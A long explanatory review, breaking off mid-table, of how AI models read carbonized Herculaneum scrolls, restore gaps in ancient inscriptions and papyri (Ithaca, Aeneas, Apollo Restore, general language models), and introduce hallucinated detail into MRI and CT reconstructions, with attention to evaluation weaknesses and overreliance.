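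To test whether the loop was learning something general, Angelotti and colleagues kept one column out of training. Text gradually appeared near the top of this column, and the improvement levelled off at around the fifth round. Memorising the labels alone would not have produced this improvement. However, nobody has a photograph or other record of where the ink in that column is, so the team judged the improvement by eye. A model that had learned to mistake fibres for ink would probably make the same mistake there, since the column comes from the same roll.

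Whole clauses of sensible Greek, such as "we will inquire into something, but we will not grasp it", are better evidence. The loop also fails on other rolls. Vesuvius Challenge reports that predictions improve and then stall in some, and that current models show little or no convincing ink in others. If the procedure invented letters, it would presumably have invented them in those rolls too.

Vesuvius Challenge also reports that a team of AI agents found a model design that nearly doubled the Dice score on PHerc. 1667 after training only on another roll, PHerc. 139. The gain in agreement is real, but it needs careful interpretation because the researchers measured it against pseudo-labels, which were a model's output that people had checked.

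### What the papyrologists accepted

Eight papyrologists, or nine according to the revision of the June paper, transcribed and interpreted the text column by column. They accepted a reading only if the mesh lay tightly on the papyrus layer and the letter shapes stayed the same when the team rendered the surface again or reran the model. Other papyrologists also had to endorse the reading independently, or the group had to settle it by consensus.

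Checking the mesh guards against text from the wrong layer. Rerunning the model exposes letters that come and go with small changes, but if the model mistakes a fibre for ink once, it will probably do so every time. Only the last criterion adds a fresh judgement, and allowing consensus weakens it, because readers who settle a letter in discussion have heard one another's guesses. The readers also worked from the same ink images. The June paper does not report how often they disagreed before conferring, which would help others judge how secure the individual letters are.

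The surviving surface covers about 860 square centimetres, with up to 12 lines in each of its 22 partial columns. About 4% of it, or 33 square centimetres, has ink that nobody could decipher securely, which the team left untranscribed. The team calls the reading complete because the papyrologists examined the whole surface and transcribed everything they could, but the text has gaps. The June transcription has only "traces" for the first four columns and a few words or parts of words for the next four. Most of the continuous sentences come from columns 13 to 20.

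Some conclusions depend on very few letters. The editors connect the treatise with Stoic philosophy partly because its last preserved column names Aristocreon, nephew and pupil of the Stoic Chrysippus. They mark several letters there as uncertain and offer two ways of dividing the line into words, which put the name in different grammatical cases. Both give the same name, so the identification is more secure than its grammatical case.

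The title of PHerc. 139 is a harder case. The team reads it as "Philodemus, On Gods, Book 8", the first evidence that this work had at least eight books. Three letters of the author's name are restorations, but Philodemus wrote so many of the books found at Herculaneum that few scholars are likely to doubt them. The book number is a reading of a single letter, Η, which the Greeks used for eight. Context hardly helps, because "Book 5" would make equally good sense. According to the revision, the model's strokes in this title are broad and broken, and show roughly where the ink lies instead of tracing the letters faithfully. A reading of surviving ink can therefore be less certain than a restoration.

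Sealed rolls also make it harder to interpret a blank. When surviving papyrus shows no letters in a scan, the scribe may have written nothing there, or the model may have missed the ink. The Vesuvius Challenge lists distinguishing "no ink" from "no ink recovered yet" among its unsolved problems. In a 2.4 µm scan of one passage, its researchers could read only τὰ μέλλοντα, "the things to come". In a 1.1 µm scan, they could also read three more words and the start of a fourth. So a better scan may let editors read a word they have to guess today, whereas they can read text lost from a broken inscription only if someone finds the missing piece.

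### A check on a different scroll

The team's best check comes from PHerc. Paris. 4, the roll from which Vesuvius Challenge contestants read several columns in 2023, using a scan with 7.91 µm pixels and an earlier ink model. The new 2.4 µm scan shows the ink as bright deposits on the papyrus, about 10 to 20 µm thick, which people can see without an ink model. Vesuvius Challenge gives the example of a letter pi that is legible this way on the flattened surface. When the team marked the deposits in three dimensions and projected them onto the flattened surface, they fell where the 2023 model had put the letters, a match Vesuvius Challenge calls "one-to-one".

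This is strong evidence, because a letter that the 2023 model had invented should have no deposit beneath it. But the three-dimensional marking was not fully independent of the earlier method. An expert picked 256 small patches of visible ink, and software searched the scan for similar material. The team then combined the result with a second detector, which had been trained on labels drawn on flattened surfaces from eight rolls, including PHerc. Paris. 4. The June abstract describes the check as "independent validation", but the revised one describes only a comparison with visible deposits. The June paper shows the old and new images side by side but does not report how many letters agree.

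The check provides less evidence about PHerc. 1667, the roll the team read in full. Its ink is too faint to pick out directly, so the team needed the model trained on fragments and could not run the check on this roll. According to the revision, the team also scanned the two rolls differently, filtering the X-ray beam with gold for PHerc. Paris. 4 and with silver for PHerc. 1667, whereas the June paper had described only the gold filter. Angelotti and colleagues limited their claim to "at least one optimized scan regime" and one state of ink preservation.

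The check on PHerc. Paris. 4 makes it much more likely that similar models find real letters in sealed rolls, but it doesn't give an error rate for single letters in PHerc. 1667. The team could get closer to that rate by running the PHerc. 1667 model on PHerc. Paris. 4 and counting its mistakes against the visible ink. They had unwrapped about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris. 4 by late June, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*, so they have plenty of material for this test.

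### Earlier claims and later corrections

Earlier reports of letters in sealed Herculaneum rolls remain in dispute. Mocella and colleagues in 2015 and Bukreeva and colleagues in 2016 reported finding writing with phase-contrast X-rays, which bring out the edges between materials. In *Investigating Herculaneum papyri* (2017), Bukreeva, Alessandrelli and colleagues then reported several long portions of Greek, which they called the largest yet detected in unopened rolls.

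Angelotti and colleagues describe the 2015 and 2016 results as candidate signals that did not establish a reproducible way of reading whole rolls. They are not neutral, since they developed a competing method, but the scans somewhat support their view. The pixels in the earlier work were 46 to 47 µm across, nearly 20 times coarser than in the new scans and more than twice the thickness of the ink deposits in PHerc. Paris. 4. Phase contrast can reveal edges finer than a pixel, so the coarse pixels do not prove that the letters were imaginary. But when the signal is so weak, a reader who expects to find Greek has little in the image to check the reading against.

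Since June 2026, the corrections to the PHerc. 1667 work seem to have come from the team itself, in the revision. Outside papyrologists do not yet appear to have published a criticism or a rereading of the columns, though they could, because the team has released the scans, the flattened surfaces and the transcription.

Another way to measure errors is to make a scroll with a known text. Dopke (2026), in *A model carbonized papyrus scroll opens a novel path*, describes a scroll that researchers wrote on modern Egyptian papyrus, carbonized, scanned with X-rays and read without unrolling. Because they know the text, they can count every false or missing letter, as geneticists can with a thinned genome. The ink contained lead, which shows up well in X-rays. Pure carbon ink would be a harder test, and a more relevant one because most of the inks at Herculaneum are carbon-based.

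## Proposing lost words in inscriptions

The ink model for PHerc. 1667 worked from the texture of an X-ray scan and had no information about Greek words. Models that restore inscriptions instead take an editor's transcription and propose letters for the gaps based on the surrounding text. The best known are Ithaca, for Greek inscriptions, and Aeneas, for Latin ones. Google DeepMind developed both with historians from several universities and published them in 2022 and 2025.

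### From a gap to a ranked list

An epigrapher enters up to 768 characters of surviving text into Ithaca, with one dash for each missing letter. Ithaca represents every character by numbers for the character itself, the word it belongs to and its position. It has word-level numbers only for the 35,884 words that occur more than ten times in its training collection, so it treats a rare name only as a string of letters. A neural network then revises the numbers for each character based on the others, so "Thessalians" in one line can affect the predictions for a gap in another. For each dash, the network gives a probability for every letter.

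Choosing the most likely letter for each position in a gap separately could produce nonsense. The three candidates for the six-letter gap in IG II² 116 begin ΣΥΜ, ΕΚΚ and ΠΡΟ, and a letter-by-letter choice might join the Σ of "alliance" to the Ρ of "proxenia". Ithaca avoids this with *beam search*, which builds whole answers step by step. It first fills the position where its top prediction has the highest probability, then recalculates the remaining positions with that letter in place, and repeats until the gap is full. Once Σ is in first position, Υ becomes much more likely in the second. At every step Ithaca keeps the 100 best partial answers, and at the end it shows the user the 20 best complete ones with their probabilities.

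Ithaca also produces *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most influenced a prediction. For one Athenian inscription, the map for the predicted date highlighted the word for generals and the name Nikias, who commanded the Athenian expedition to Sicily that the text concerns. These maps help historians see where to look, but Ithaca also produces them for its wrong suggestions.

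Neither model examines the damaged letters when it restores a text. Aeneas accepts a photograph of the stone but uses it only to estimate where the inscription comes from. McGovern and colleagues point out that Ithaca drops the dots that editors put under doubtful letters and treats those letters as certain. In Bayesian terms, the ranked list therefore comes almost entirely from the prior. In the invented example, the slanting stroke that moved "alliance" ahead of "assembly" would not affect the list, so the epigrapher would have to account for the stroke afterwards.

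Ithaca uses only the length of the gap itself. An epigrapher can count the missing letters if the mason cut them on a regular grid, but not if the stone has broken off at one side. An epigrapher who types five dashes instead of six will never see "alliance" on Ithaca's list. Aeneas has a separate sign for a gap of unknown length. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Aeneas's top 20 suggestions included the right answer for 73% of gaps of up to ten letters, and for 58% when the length was unknown.

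Aeneas also retrieves parallels. It converts each of more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions into an *embedding*, a set of numbers, so that texts with similar wording, date and origin are close together. It then returns the inscriptions nearest to the one under study, whereas a string search finds only texts that contain the same letters. The retrieved texts resemble the inscription as a whole, so they are not necessarily the reason for a particular restoration. But a historian can read them and judge their relevance more easily than they could assess a probability.

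### Two students and a list of twenty

The 2022 experiment on Ithaca was the first to measure how such a list affects people's restorations. Assael and colleagues hid between one and ten letters in texts that Ithaca had not been trained on and asked two graduate students of ancient history to restore them. Both had seven years of training and specialised in Greek history and documents. The researchers considered them better at this task than the average ancient historian but not yet equal to established epigraphers. The students could search Ithaca's training texts for parallels, and they averaged 50 restorations in two hours. They also restored passages while seeing Ithaca's top 20 suggestions.

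| Who restored the text | Passages restored correctly | Right answer in top 20 | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | – | 59.6% |
| Pythia, an earlier model (2019) | 32.6% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 78.3% | 26.3% |
| Students with Ithaca's list | 71.7% | – | 18.3% |

The character error rate is the number of letter edits needed to correct a restoration, divided by the length of the gap. All the figures weight each gap length equally.

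If the students' passages were about as hard as the rest of the test set, these averages show roughly where their right answers came from. In 100 passages, Ithaca would list the right answer first in about 62, lower down in about 16, and not at all in about 22. With the list, the students got about 72 right. They would have got about 62 by copying the top suggestion every time, so at least ten of their right answers came from passages where that suggestion was wrong and they chose a lower one or supplied their own. Without the list they got only about 25 right, so at least 46 of the 72 were answers they had not found by their own searching. Most of the correct text therefore came from the model, and the students contributed mainly by choosing well.

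They gave about 28 wrong answers, but the list lacked the right answer in only about 22 cases, so at least six times they passed over a right answer that was on it.

The students' rise from 25% to 72% with the list is too large to be due to chance, but their lead over Ithaca alone is less certain. Ithaca's scores come from a test set of 7,811 inscriptions, and the students worked on a small part of it. If their 72% is based on about 100 passages, chance could move it by about nine points either way, nearly all of their lead over the model.

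The test also left out part of an epigrapher's usual contribution. Because the letters were hidden, the students had no worn strokes to compare with a suggestion and could judge it only by the surrounding text and its parallels. Assael and colleagues describe the experiment as a measure of how hard the task is and how much cooperation might help, not as a contest between historians and machines.

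### Twenty-three historians

The study of Aeneas was larger. Google DeepMind invited 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to restore, date and place texts from a set of 60. They did each task unaided first, and then either with parallels Aeneas had retrieved or with both the parallels and its predictions. The participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under time pressure, according to Trevor Evans, an ancient historian at Macquarie University who was not part of the project (*AI for the ancient world*, 2025).

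ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind Builds AI That Helps Archaeologists Piece Together Roman Writings* reports that historians restoring texts alone had a character error rate of 39%. With predictions from the AI model Aeneas, their rate fell to 21%, which was lower than the model's own. In a ten-letter gap, that means about two letters to correct instead of four. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025), the *Nature* paper on Aeneas, likewise reports that historians paired with the model did better than either alone at restoring texts and identifying where they came from. For dating, it gives only the model's own result, an average of 13 years from the range that historians accept.

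Their two most quoted figures are that historians found the parallels useful as starting points in 90% of cases and that the historians' confidence rose by 44%. The 90% figure does not measure the quality of the restorations. One participant, whom Google DeepMind quotes anonymously, said that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription".

Whether confidence rose more than accuracy depends on the measure of accuracy. The error rate fell by 18 percentage points, or 46% of its starting level. The share of letters that needed no correction rose from about 61% to about 79%, an increase of roughly 30%. If the 44% rise in confidence is also relative, it is close to the fall in errors but larger than the rise in correct letters. The confidence figure also covers dating and placing, so it is not exactly comparable to the error rate for restoration.

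Even a perfect match between the two averages would not show whether historians became more confident only when Aeneas had helped them. Their confidence could rise equally on 50 inscriptions where it had helped and ten where it had misled them, and the average would still look good. Separating these cases would require recording confidence for each answer and comparing it with whether that answer was right. Part of the improvement may also have come from seeing each text a second time, since the historians always worked unaided first.

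### What a test of overreliance would have to add

Assael and colleagues do not report how often Ithaca's list led a student to adopt a wrong suggestion. Google DeepMind's account of the Aeneas study gives averages for each condition but not that rate, which can't be calculated from averages. In the Ithaca study, the students' totals would be the same whether they kept all 25 right answers they could find alone or abandoned all 25 and gained 72 others. The second case is very unlikely, but the published scores don't rule it out.

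The Aeneas study did collect a first answer before showing any output, as the switch rate and the hold rate require, so its records might yield both. The hold rate, however, would rest on very few cases. In the Ithaca test, the students alone were right about 25% of the time, and the model's first suggestion was wrong about 38% of the time. If these were independent, the student would have been right and the model wrong on about ten passages in 100. The real number was probably lower, because people and models both do better on short, formulaic gaps.

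An experiment on overreliance would have to plant errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. Some lists of suggestions could omit the right word or rank a common formula above the correct rare name. Participants would need some evidence against each planted error, such as a dialect form elsewhere in the text or a surviving stroke visible in a photograph, because otherwise accepting it would just be bad luck. Some participants should take a second look without any model, to measure how much a second look helps on its own. "Leave the gap open" should also count as an answer, because editors can choose it and it is often right.

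Evans expects Aeneas to let epigraphers work beyond the regions and periods they specialise in. Outside their specialism they would gain most from the model, but they would also have the least knowledge for catching its mistakes. An experiment could give the same specialists texts from their own field and from a distant one, and compare how often they keep their correct answers in each.

In the timed trial by McGovern and colleagues, six papyrologists restored a tax receipt from Roman Egypt, signed by one Germanos, in which the issuer's name could also be restored as Germanos. Three of the four who worked unaided left the name out, while both of those who had the Apollo Restore list, where it came first, restored it. In the same trial, two epigraphers explicitly judged 15 of the model's suggestions and rejected four as wrong or unlikely. Another participant reported choosing a restoration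 other than the model's top suggestion "a few times". These experts did not simply copy the list, but McGovern and colleagues do not report how often they accepted a suggestion they should have rejected.

### Formulas, names and an altar without a gap

Evans welcomes the retrieval of parallels but doubts the value of restoration. He thinks it is probably the least useful part of Aeneas for research, because it is equivalent to a human scholar's speculation and has the same power "to lead the unwary to unsafe conclusions". Dating carries less of this risk. An estimated date draws on clues from the whole text, and Aeneas presents it as a distribution of probabilities. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, that distribution had two peaks, matching the two dates that historians defend. A restored word fills a single gap, and once an editor has printed it,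 readers don't see the alternatives.

Critics also expect models to favour common wording. Ancient Origins, a popular history site, reports the worries of unnamed epigraphers. It argues that the most important inscriptions often depart from convention and that real damage often affects names and dates. The site is a weak source, but tests on inscriptions and other documents support its argument.

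In one of these tests, McGovern and colleagues compared Apollo Restore with Ithaca on Greek inscriptions, after removing every text that shared a run of 25 letters with Ithaca's collection. This excluded many of the most formulaic inscriptions and left 1,482. For hidden gaps of up to ten letters, Ithaca's top 20 suggestions included the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 78% in its own 2022 test. Some of the fall may have other causes. McGovern and colleagues were testing a competitor, and they seem to have used an older version of Ithaca, because they describe it as unable to work without an exact gap length, while Google DeepMind says that it added this ability in 2025. Even so, a fall of 35 percentage points suggests that Ithaca owed much of its earlier success to phrases that had appeared in its training texts.

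*Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* measures the effect within single documents. The researchers trained Aeneas further on 1,184 notarial records from medieval Bologna, mostly sales, gifts and leases. Each record opens with stock phrases for the invocation and the date, and many survive with a *rogatio*, the notary's working note of who agreed to what. Aeneas's first suggestion was right for 68% of gaps in the opening formulas and 41% in the working notes. About one word in five in the notes occurs nowhere else in the notes, compared with one in 15 for the openings. Fewer notes than openings survive to train on, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

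Two epigraphers who tried Apollo Restore noticed that it tended to propose restorations more typical of papyri, which make up much of its specialised training data. It completed a name beginning Am- and ending -ades as Ammoniades, and interpreted a word for street paving as bedding. In a damaged verse epitaph from Corcyra, it proposed two archaic forms of a name that suited the poetic style, but both were unlikely because the grammar called for a different case. A specialist can catch that mistake from the text alone, but a reader impressed by the style might not.

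Apollo Restore does not always favor formulas, however, and experts also complained that it handled them inconsistently. In an inscription from Messene, it supplied two of three categories of competition that the first editor had missed, which made the gap longer and changed the restoration of the whole text. A second edition in 2012 had already reached the same conclusion. If that edition or something like it was in the training data, the model may have reproduced the answer instead of inferring it.

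*The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a post on a blog about the Roman army, complains that the *Nature* paper on Aeneas demonstrates the model on an altar from Mainz that has no missing text. According to the post, the researchers removed two words, *loci pro*, from a dedication "to the guardian of this place, for the health" of the donor and his family, and asked Aeneas to restore them. The post reports that Aeneas's first suggestion supplied nothing for *loci*, its second was right, and its third and fourth replaced *loci* with *Aug* and *sacr*, abbreviations for "august" and "sacred".

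The charge is correct. Epigraphic Database Heidelberg's *Votive inscription from Mogontiacum* prints the altar's full text, and its only brackets expand abbreviations or add a letter the carver left out. An editor checked the text against the stone. The inscription also names the consuls of its year, which dates it to 15 July 211. Aeneas's average estimate of 214 is close enough for a model that works in ten-year steps, but anyone who can read the last two lines can get the exact date without it. The post's transcription of the second altar, which Aeneas retrieved as the closest parallel, shows no gap either.

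Removing words from a complete text is a normal way to test restoration, but the showcase is weak because both results were easy to get. The post finds *pro* before 2,920 of the 2,976 cases of *salute* in a large database, so the missing *pro* was predictable. Both altars honour the same goddesses, use the same phrase for the donor's health and are dated to the same day of the year, so a plain search for the goddesses' name would have found the parallel. Aeneas should have an advantage over plain search where related texts don't share words. The *Res Gestae* is a better example, because Aeneas linked it to the language of Roman legal documents, a connection that historians had not noted before, according to Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*.

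The developers mostly reply that they never meant the restorations as answers. Ancient Origins quotes Thea Sommerschield, the historian who led the project with DeepMind's Yannis Assael, as saying that users should treat the restorations as hypotheses. It also quotes their colleague Jonathan Prag as saying that users must be able to use the tool critically. Assael and colleagues had defended Ithaca's training data in the same way. This is a fair account of the tools' purpose, but the two studies were not designed to test whether historians do treat the suggestions as hypotheses.

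### General-purpose models and damaged texts in 2026

Ithaca and Aeneas learned from inscriptions alone. Researchers have also tried general-purpose language models, which learn from large amounts of mixed text. Two studies in 2026 compared these models with specialised ones at restoring hidden passages. McGovern and colleagues used 200 gaps of up to 20 letters in Greek documentary papyri, weighting every length equally. The Bologna study used mostly shorter gaps in documents that had never been public, so no model could have seen them before. The figures show how often the first suggestion was right.

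| Text | Model | Length of gap given | Length not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek papyri | Apollo Restore (specialised) | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Latin records | Aeneas, trained further (specialised) | 50.7% | 24.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.4% | 23.9% |
| | Llama 70B | 5.6% | 3.5% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable with each other, because the gaps differ in length and the texts in difficulty. Within each half, the specialised model scores higher when it is given the length of the gap. In the Latin test, DeepSeek matched Aeneas when the models were not given the length. DeepSeek had not been trained on the Bologna records and had only a few worked examples and a list of words that often occurred next to the gap. Those aids raised its score on gaps of known length from 20% to 26%, so a general model's result depends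 a good deal on what researchers give it.

In this test, the specialised models, when they were given the length of the gap, were about three times as accurate as the best general model on the Greek papyri and about twice as accurate on the Latin records. McGovern and colleagues treat the low scores of Claude and GPT as a real limit on what such models can do. That claim is too strong, because 200 gaps are a small sample and the test did not include the much stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

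The Latin test also shows that a list of suggestions is much less useful for longer gaps. Aeneas's top ten suggestions included the right answer 87% of the time for gaps of up to seven letters, but 35% of the time for longer ones. Its first suggestion was right for 29% of the longer gaps, so the right answer usually came first or did not appear at all. In about two out of three of these cases, the historian is choosing among ten wrong answers. When Aeneas was not given the length of a long gap, its first suggestion was right only 6% of the time.

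There is less evidence on restoring cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. *Finetuning LLMs for EvaCun 2025 Token Prediction Shared Task* (Jon and Bojar, 2025) describes training language models to restore missing words in Akkadian and Sumerian for a competition. The organisers supplied texts that scholars had already interpreted and written out in Latin letters. This removed one of the hardest steps, working out what each sign means, since a single cuneiform sign can stand for a word, a syllable or the category of the word before it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of newer models in 2026.

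McGovern and colleagues also asked 20 papyrologists, epigraphers and philologists to judge suggestions for real gaps. In a blind comparison on inscriptions, the experts preferred Apollo Restore's suggestions in 58% of cases and Ithaca's in 28%. The researchers also report that Apollo Restore did at least as well as the published editors in 77% of gaps in documentary papyri, including the 63% where model and editor proposed the same text. Where the two differed, the experts preferred the editor's version in 55% of cases and the model's in 16%, again in a blind comparison, and rated them equal in 21%.

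Unlike in the Ithaca and Aeneas studies, experts in the blind design did not know which suggestions came from a model, so they could not defer to one for that reason. But they were judging plausibility, and for a real gap nobody can confirm whether they were right.

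## Supplied detail in medical scans

Completions in medical scans are easier to check than restorations of real gaps, because researchers can take a full set of scan measurements from a patient, hide most of them from a model, and compare the model's image with the one made from the full set.

### Why scanners measure less

An MRI scanner collects an image's spatial frequencies one line at a time. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that the magnetic hardware limits how fast it can do this, so scanners skip lines to save time. A shorter scan gives the patient less time to move and blur the image, and it lets a hospital examine more people. Scanners have long recovered skipped lines by combining the signals of several receiving coils. Models trained on earlier scans let them skip more.

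In computed tomography (CT), the reason to measure less is to limit radiation. A CT scanner passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and radiologists try to use the lowest dose that still answers the medical question. Weaker X-rays give noisier measurements, and fewer angles leave some directions unmeasured. In both cases, a model can make the image look clean by drawing on scans of other patients.

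### Two pixels and one sum

MRI and CT both fit the same equation:

y = Ax + n

A is the scanner's operation, as in the earlier MRI formula. Here x is the true image as a list of pixel values (m in that formula), y is what the scanner records (d in that formula), and n is noise.

Take an image of only two pixels and a scanner that measures only their sum. The scanner records 10, and there is no noise. The images (8, 2) and (2, 8) both fit. If the brighter pixel is a lesion, the first image puts it on the left and the second on the right. Each image splits into two parts:

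(8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, −3)

(2, 8) = (5, 5) + (−3, 3)

The measurement fixes the first part, (5, 5), which is the same for both images. The second part adds up to zero, so the scanner does not register it and the measurement leaves it free. For any scanner of this kind, the general rule is:

measured part = A⁺Ax

free part = x − A⁺Ax

The *pseudoinverse* A⁺ turns measurements back into the smallest image that fits them. In the example, it splits the sum equally between the two pixels.

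Suppose a model has learned from patients whose bright pixel was on the left nine times in ten. It will return (8, 2). For a patient whose true image is (2, 8), the error is (6, −6), all of it in the free part. Many reconstruction programs include a *data consistency* step, which runs the finished image back through A and corrects any mismatch with the raw measurements. This step would catch (7, 2), which adds up to 9 instead of the measured 10, but it would pass (8, 2). Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, used a program with such a step to reduce the risk of invented anatomy. The step keeps the image consistent with the raw measurements, but it cannot correct an error in the free part.

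Noise enlarges the part of the image that the measurements leave free. Suppose the scanner also measures the difference between the two pixels, but records only a hundredth of it, with noise of about 0.1. The image (8, 2) then gives 0.06 and (2, 8) gives −0.06, and the noise is larger than either reading. So the difference is still unknown in practice, although two measurements would be enough to determine two pixels without noise. Bhadra and colleagues therefore count as measured only what a method can recover without greatly magnifying the noise, and researchers have to choose how much magnification to tolerate. Lowering the dose of a CT scan adds noise, so it enlarges the free part even if the scanner uses every angle.

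In an MRI scan with one coil, the measured part is the image produced by putting zeros in the skipped lines, and the free part is whatever the model fills in there. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects a quarter of the lines and the model supplies the other three quarters of the frequencies. Scanners normally keep the central lines, which carry the broad shapes and most of the contrast, so the picture depends on the model less than that fraction suggests. The skipped lines mostly carry fine detail, such as the edges of a small lesion.

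### What counts as a hallucination

Bhadra and colleagues use this split to define hallucinations. Wherever the method has filled in the free part, they subtract the free part of the true image from that of the reconstructed image. In the example, (3, −3) minus (−3, 3) gives (6, −6). The calculation needs the true image, so researchers can do it in experiments but not for a patient who has had only the fast scan. Errors in the measured part are easier to find because anyone with the raw data can check for them. The measured part of (7, 2), for example, is (4.5, 4.5) when it should be (5, 5).

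The definition separates hallucinations from other faults. Noise comes from n and would look different if the scan were repeated. A plain reconstruction that returned (5, 5) would hide the lesion in both patients, but it would not contain a hallucination, because it adds nothing to the free part. Ordinary artefacts come from causes such as metal implants, movement or a wrong description of the scanner. When Bhadra and colleagues deliberately disturbed the raw data in simulated MRI scans, the same false structure appeared with three reconstruction methods, two of which had learned nothing from other patients. They attributed it to the disturbance and did not count it as a hallucination.

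The same simulations partly support the use of learned priors. On adult brains like those in its training data, the trained model hallucinated less than the two untrained methods, which smoothed away fine structures. It lost this advantage on children's brains.

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, propose a different definition. They call an error a hallucination if it looks plausible to the person using the image, whatever caused it. Obvious errors that a user can trace to the device do not count. A hallucination is "impactful" if it harms performance on the medical task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. The two definitions often agree, but not always.

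| Error in the image | Bhadra and colleagues | Granstedt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model adds a realistic fold to a brain | hallucination | hallucination |
| Disturbed raw data produce a realistic false structure | not a hallucination | hallucination |
| A model predicts the unscanned half of a body and produces nonsense | hallucination | not a hallucination |
| A plain CT reconstruction shows streaks because angles are missing | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |

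The definition based on the free part is exact, and engineers can use it to see that the prior needs attention. But it leaves out some false structures that would fool a radiologist. The definition based on plausibility includes them, but its boundary is vague, since an error that deceives a student may be obvious to a specialist. Granstedt and colleagues accept that the threshold probably varies with the observer and the task.

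Their main argument for including plausibility is that a model could make fewer harmful errors than an older method and still do patients more harm. A radiologist who sees that a program has smoothed a lesion too much can switch the smoothing off, but will not correct an error that looks like anatomy. In one of their CT examples, a model sharpened an image that the researchers had made four times coarser. It drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and the mistake was clear only when compared with the original image.

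Iagaru and colleagues add a way to calculate how large a false detail can be. If two pixels sum to 10 and neither can be negative, the possible images range from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If no tissue is brighter than 8, they range only from (8, 2) to (2, 8). A method that returns only realistic images that agree with the data cannot make an error larger than the distance between the two most different images of this kind. Iagaru and colleagues estimate this distance from a collection of example images, so they do not need the patient's true image. If the collection contains nothing like the patient's disease, the calculated limit may be too low.

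### Errors provoked on purpose

Some false details come from missing information, as in the two-pixel example, and no method can rule them out. Others arise because a model makes poor use of information that it has. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, found errors of this kind in six networks for MRI and CT. They searched for a small change r to the image that would make the reconstruction f change as much as possible:

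make ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while keeping ‖r‖ small

Changes that were almost invisible in the image caused several of the networks to produce severe artefacts, some of which looked like real anatomy. An older method with a hand-designed prior reconstructed the same altered data without trouble, so the measurements still contained enough information to recover the image.

Antun and colleagues also added small details to the images, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and looked for them in the reconstructions. One CT network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. An MRI network called Deep MRI kept them well, although it had never seen letters or card symbols. However, it was highly unstable when the researchers made tiny changes. The researchers also gave five of the networks more measurements than in training. Three produced worse images, one stopped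 improving, and only Deep MRI improved as an older method would. A hospital that changed its scan settings to take more measurements could therefore get worse images.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) ran a more specific test on two well-known networks, U-Net and VarNet, already trained on the fastMRI collection of knee and brain scans. An algorithm searched for a tiny change to the raw measurements that would make the network add a short white line to the middle of the image without changing the rest.

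They measured the effect with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images for brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 when they are identical. Without a network, images made from the raw data before and after the change had an SSIM of 1.00, after rounding. The networks' reconstructions averaged between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the network and the type of scan. The damage often spread well beyond the line. The shape of the joint changed in some knee scans, and the networks added folds that did not exist to some brain scans.

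The researchers then tried to detect the altered scans without a full reference. They reconstructed the same data with an older method and checked whether the network's image matched that reconstruction less well when the data had been altered. The scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely, so no cut-off could separate them. Standard quality scores can therefore miss a false detail even when researchers know it is there.

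The implications for ordinary scans are less clear. Buğday and colleagues argue that noise alone could trigger such errors in practice, but they tested changes optimised by an algorithm, and random noise is very unlikely to take that form. They judged the images themselves, without radiologists. They also cite one study that found networks resilient to such changes and another that found older methods vulnerable too. Their experiment shows that the networks can produce convincing false structures, but it did not measure how often they do so for patients.

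### High scores and false vessels

The second fastMRI challenge, in 2020, provides evidence from errors that nobody deliberately caused. Muckley and colleagues gave eight teams thousands of brain scans for training, then asked them to reconstruct other scans from partial data. In each part of the competition, six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience ranked images from the three teams with the highest structural similarity (SSIM) scores. They judged how well the images showed disease, using the full image as a reference.

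The radiologists sometimes saw little difference between the finalists at fourfold acceleration, but several said that none of the images would be acceptable at eightfold. They also found hallucinations. One model drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal, and another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In some cases a model made an abnormality look like a normal fold or vessel. This is probably the most dangerous kind of error, because the radiologist has no reason to look again.

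These images had high SSIM scores because a false vessel covers a tiny share of the pixels and hardly affects an average over the whole image. SSIM still worked for ranking the methods, since the finalist with the highest score also got the best rating from radiologists in 16 of 18 cases. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, concluded that the best available safeguard was to have radiologists inspect the images and hope that they would spot the errors. However, the radiologists in the challenge could compare each image with the full one, which a radiologist reading a fast scan in a hospital doesn't have.

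### Searching an image window by window

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, address the problem of averaging by comparing small windows of the image. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation, slides a window across the reconstructed image and a full reference. It breaks each window down into levels of detail, from broad shapes to fine grain, and calculates the agreement at each level:

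FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* ÷ √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the frequencies of the two windows, the star marks a complex conjugate, and the sums cover all frequencies at level q. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Broad shapes nearly always agree, while the finest grain is mostly noise and nearly always disagrees. Kc and colleagues noticed that false details appear at the scales in between, so the method flags a window if agreement drops below a set value at too coarse a level.

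They tested it on four MRI scans of children's brains, divided into 196 windows. The network in the test had learned from adults.

| Reconstruction | Share of the data used | Windows flagged |
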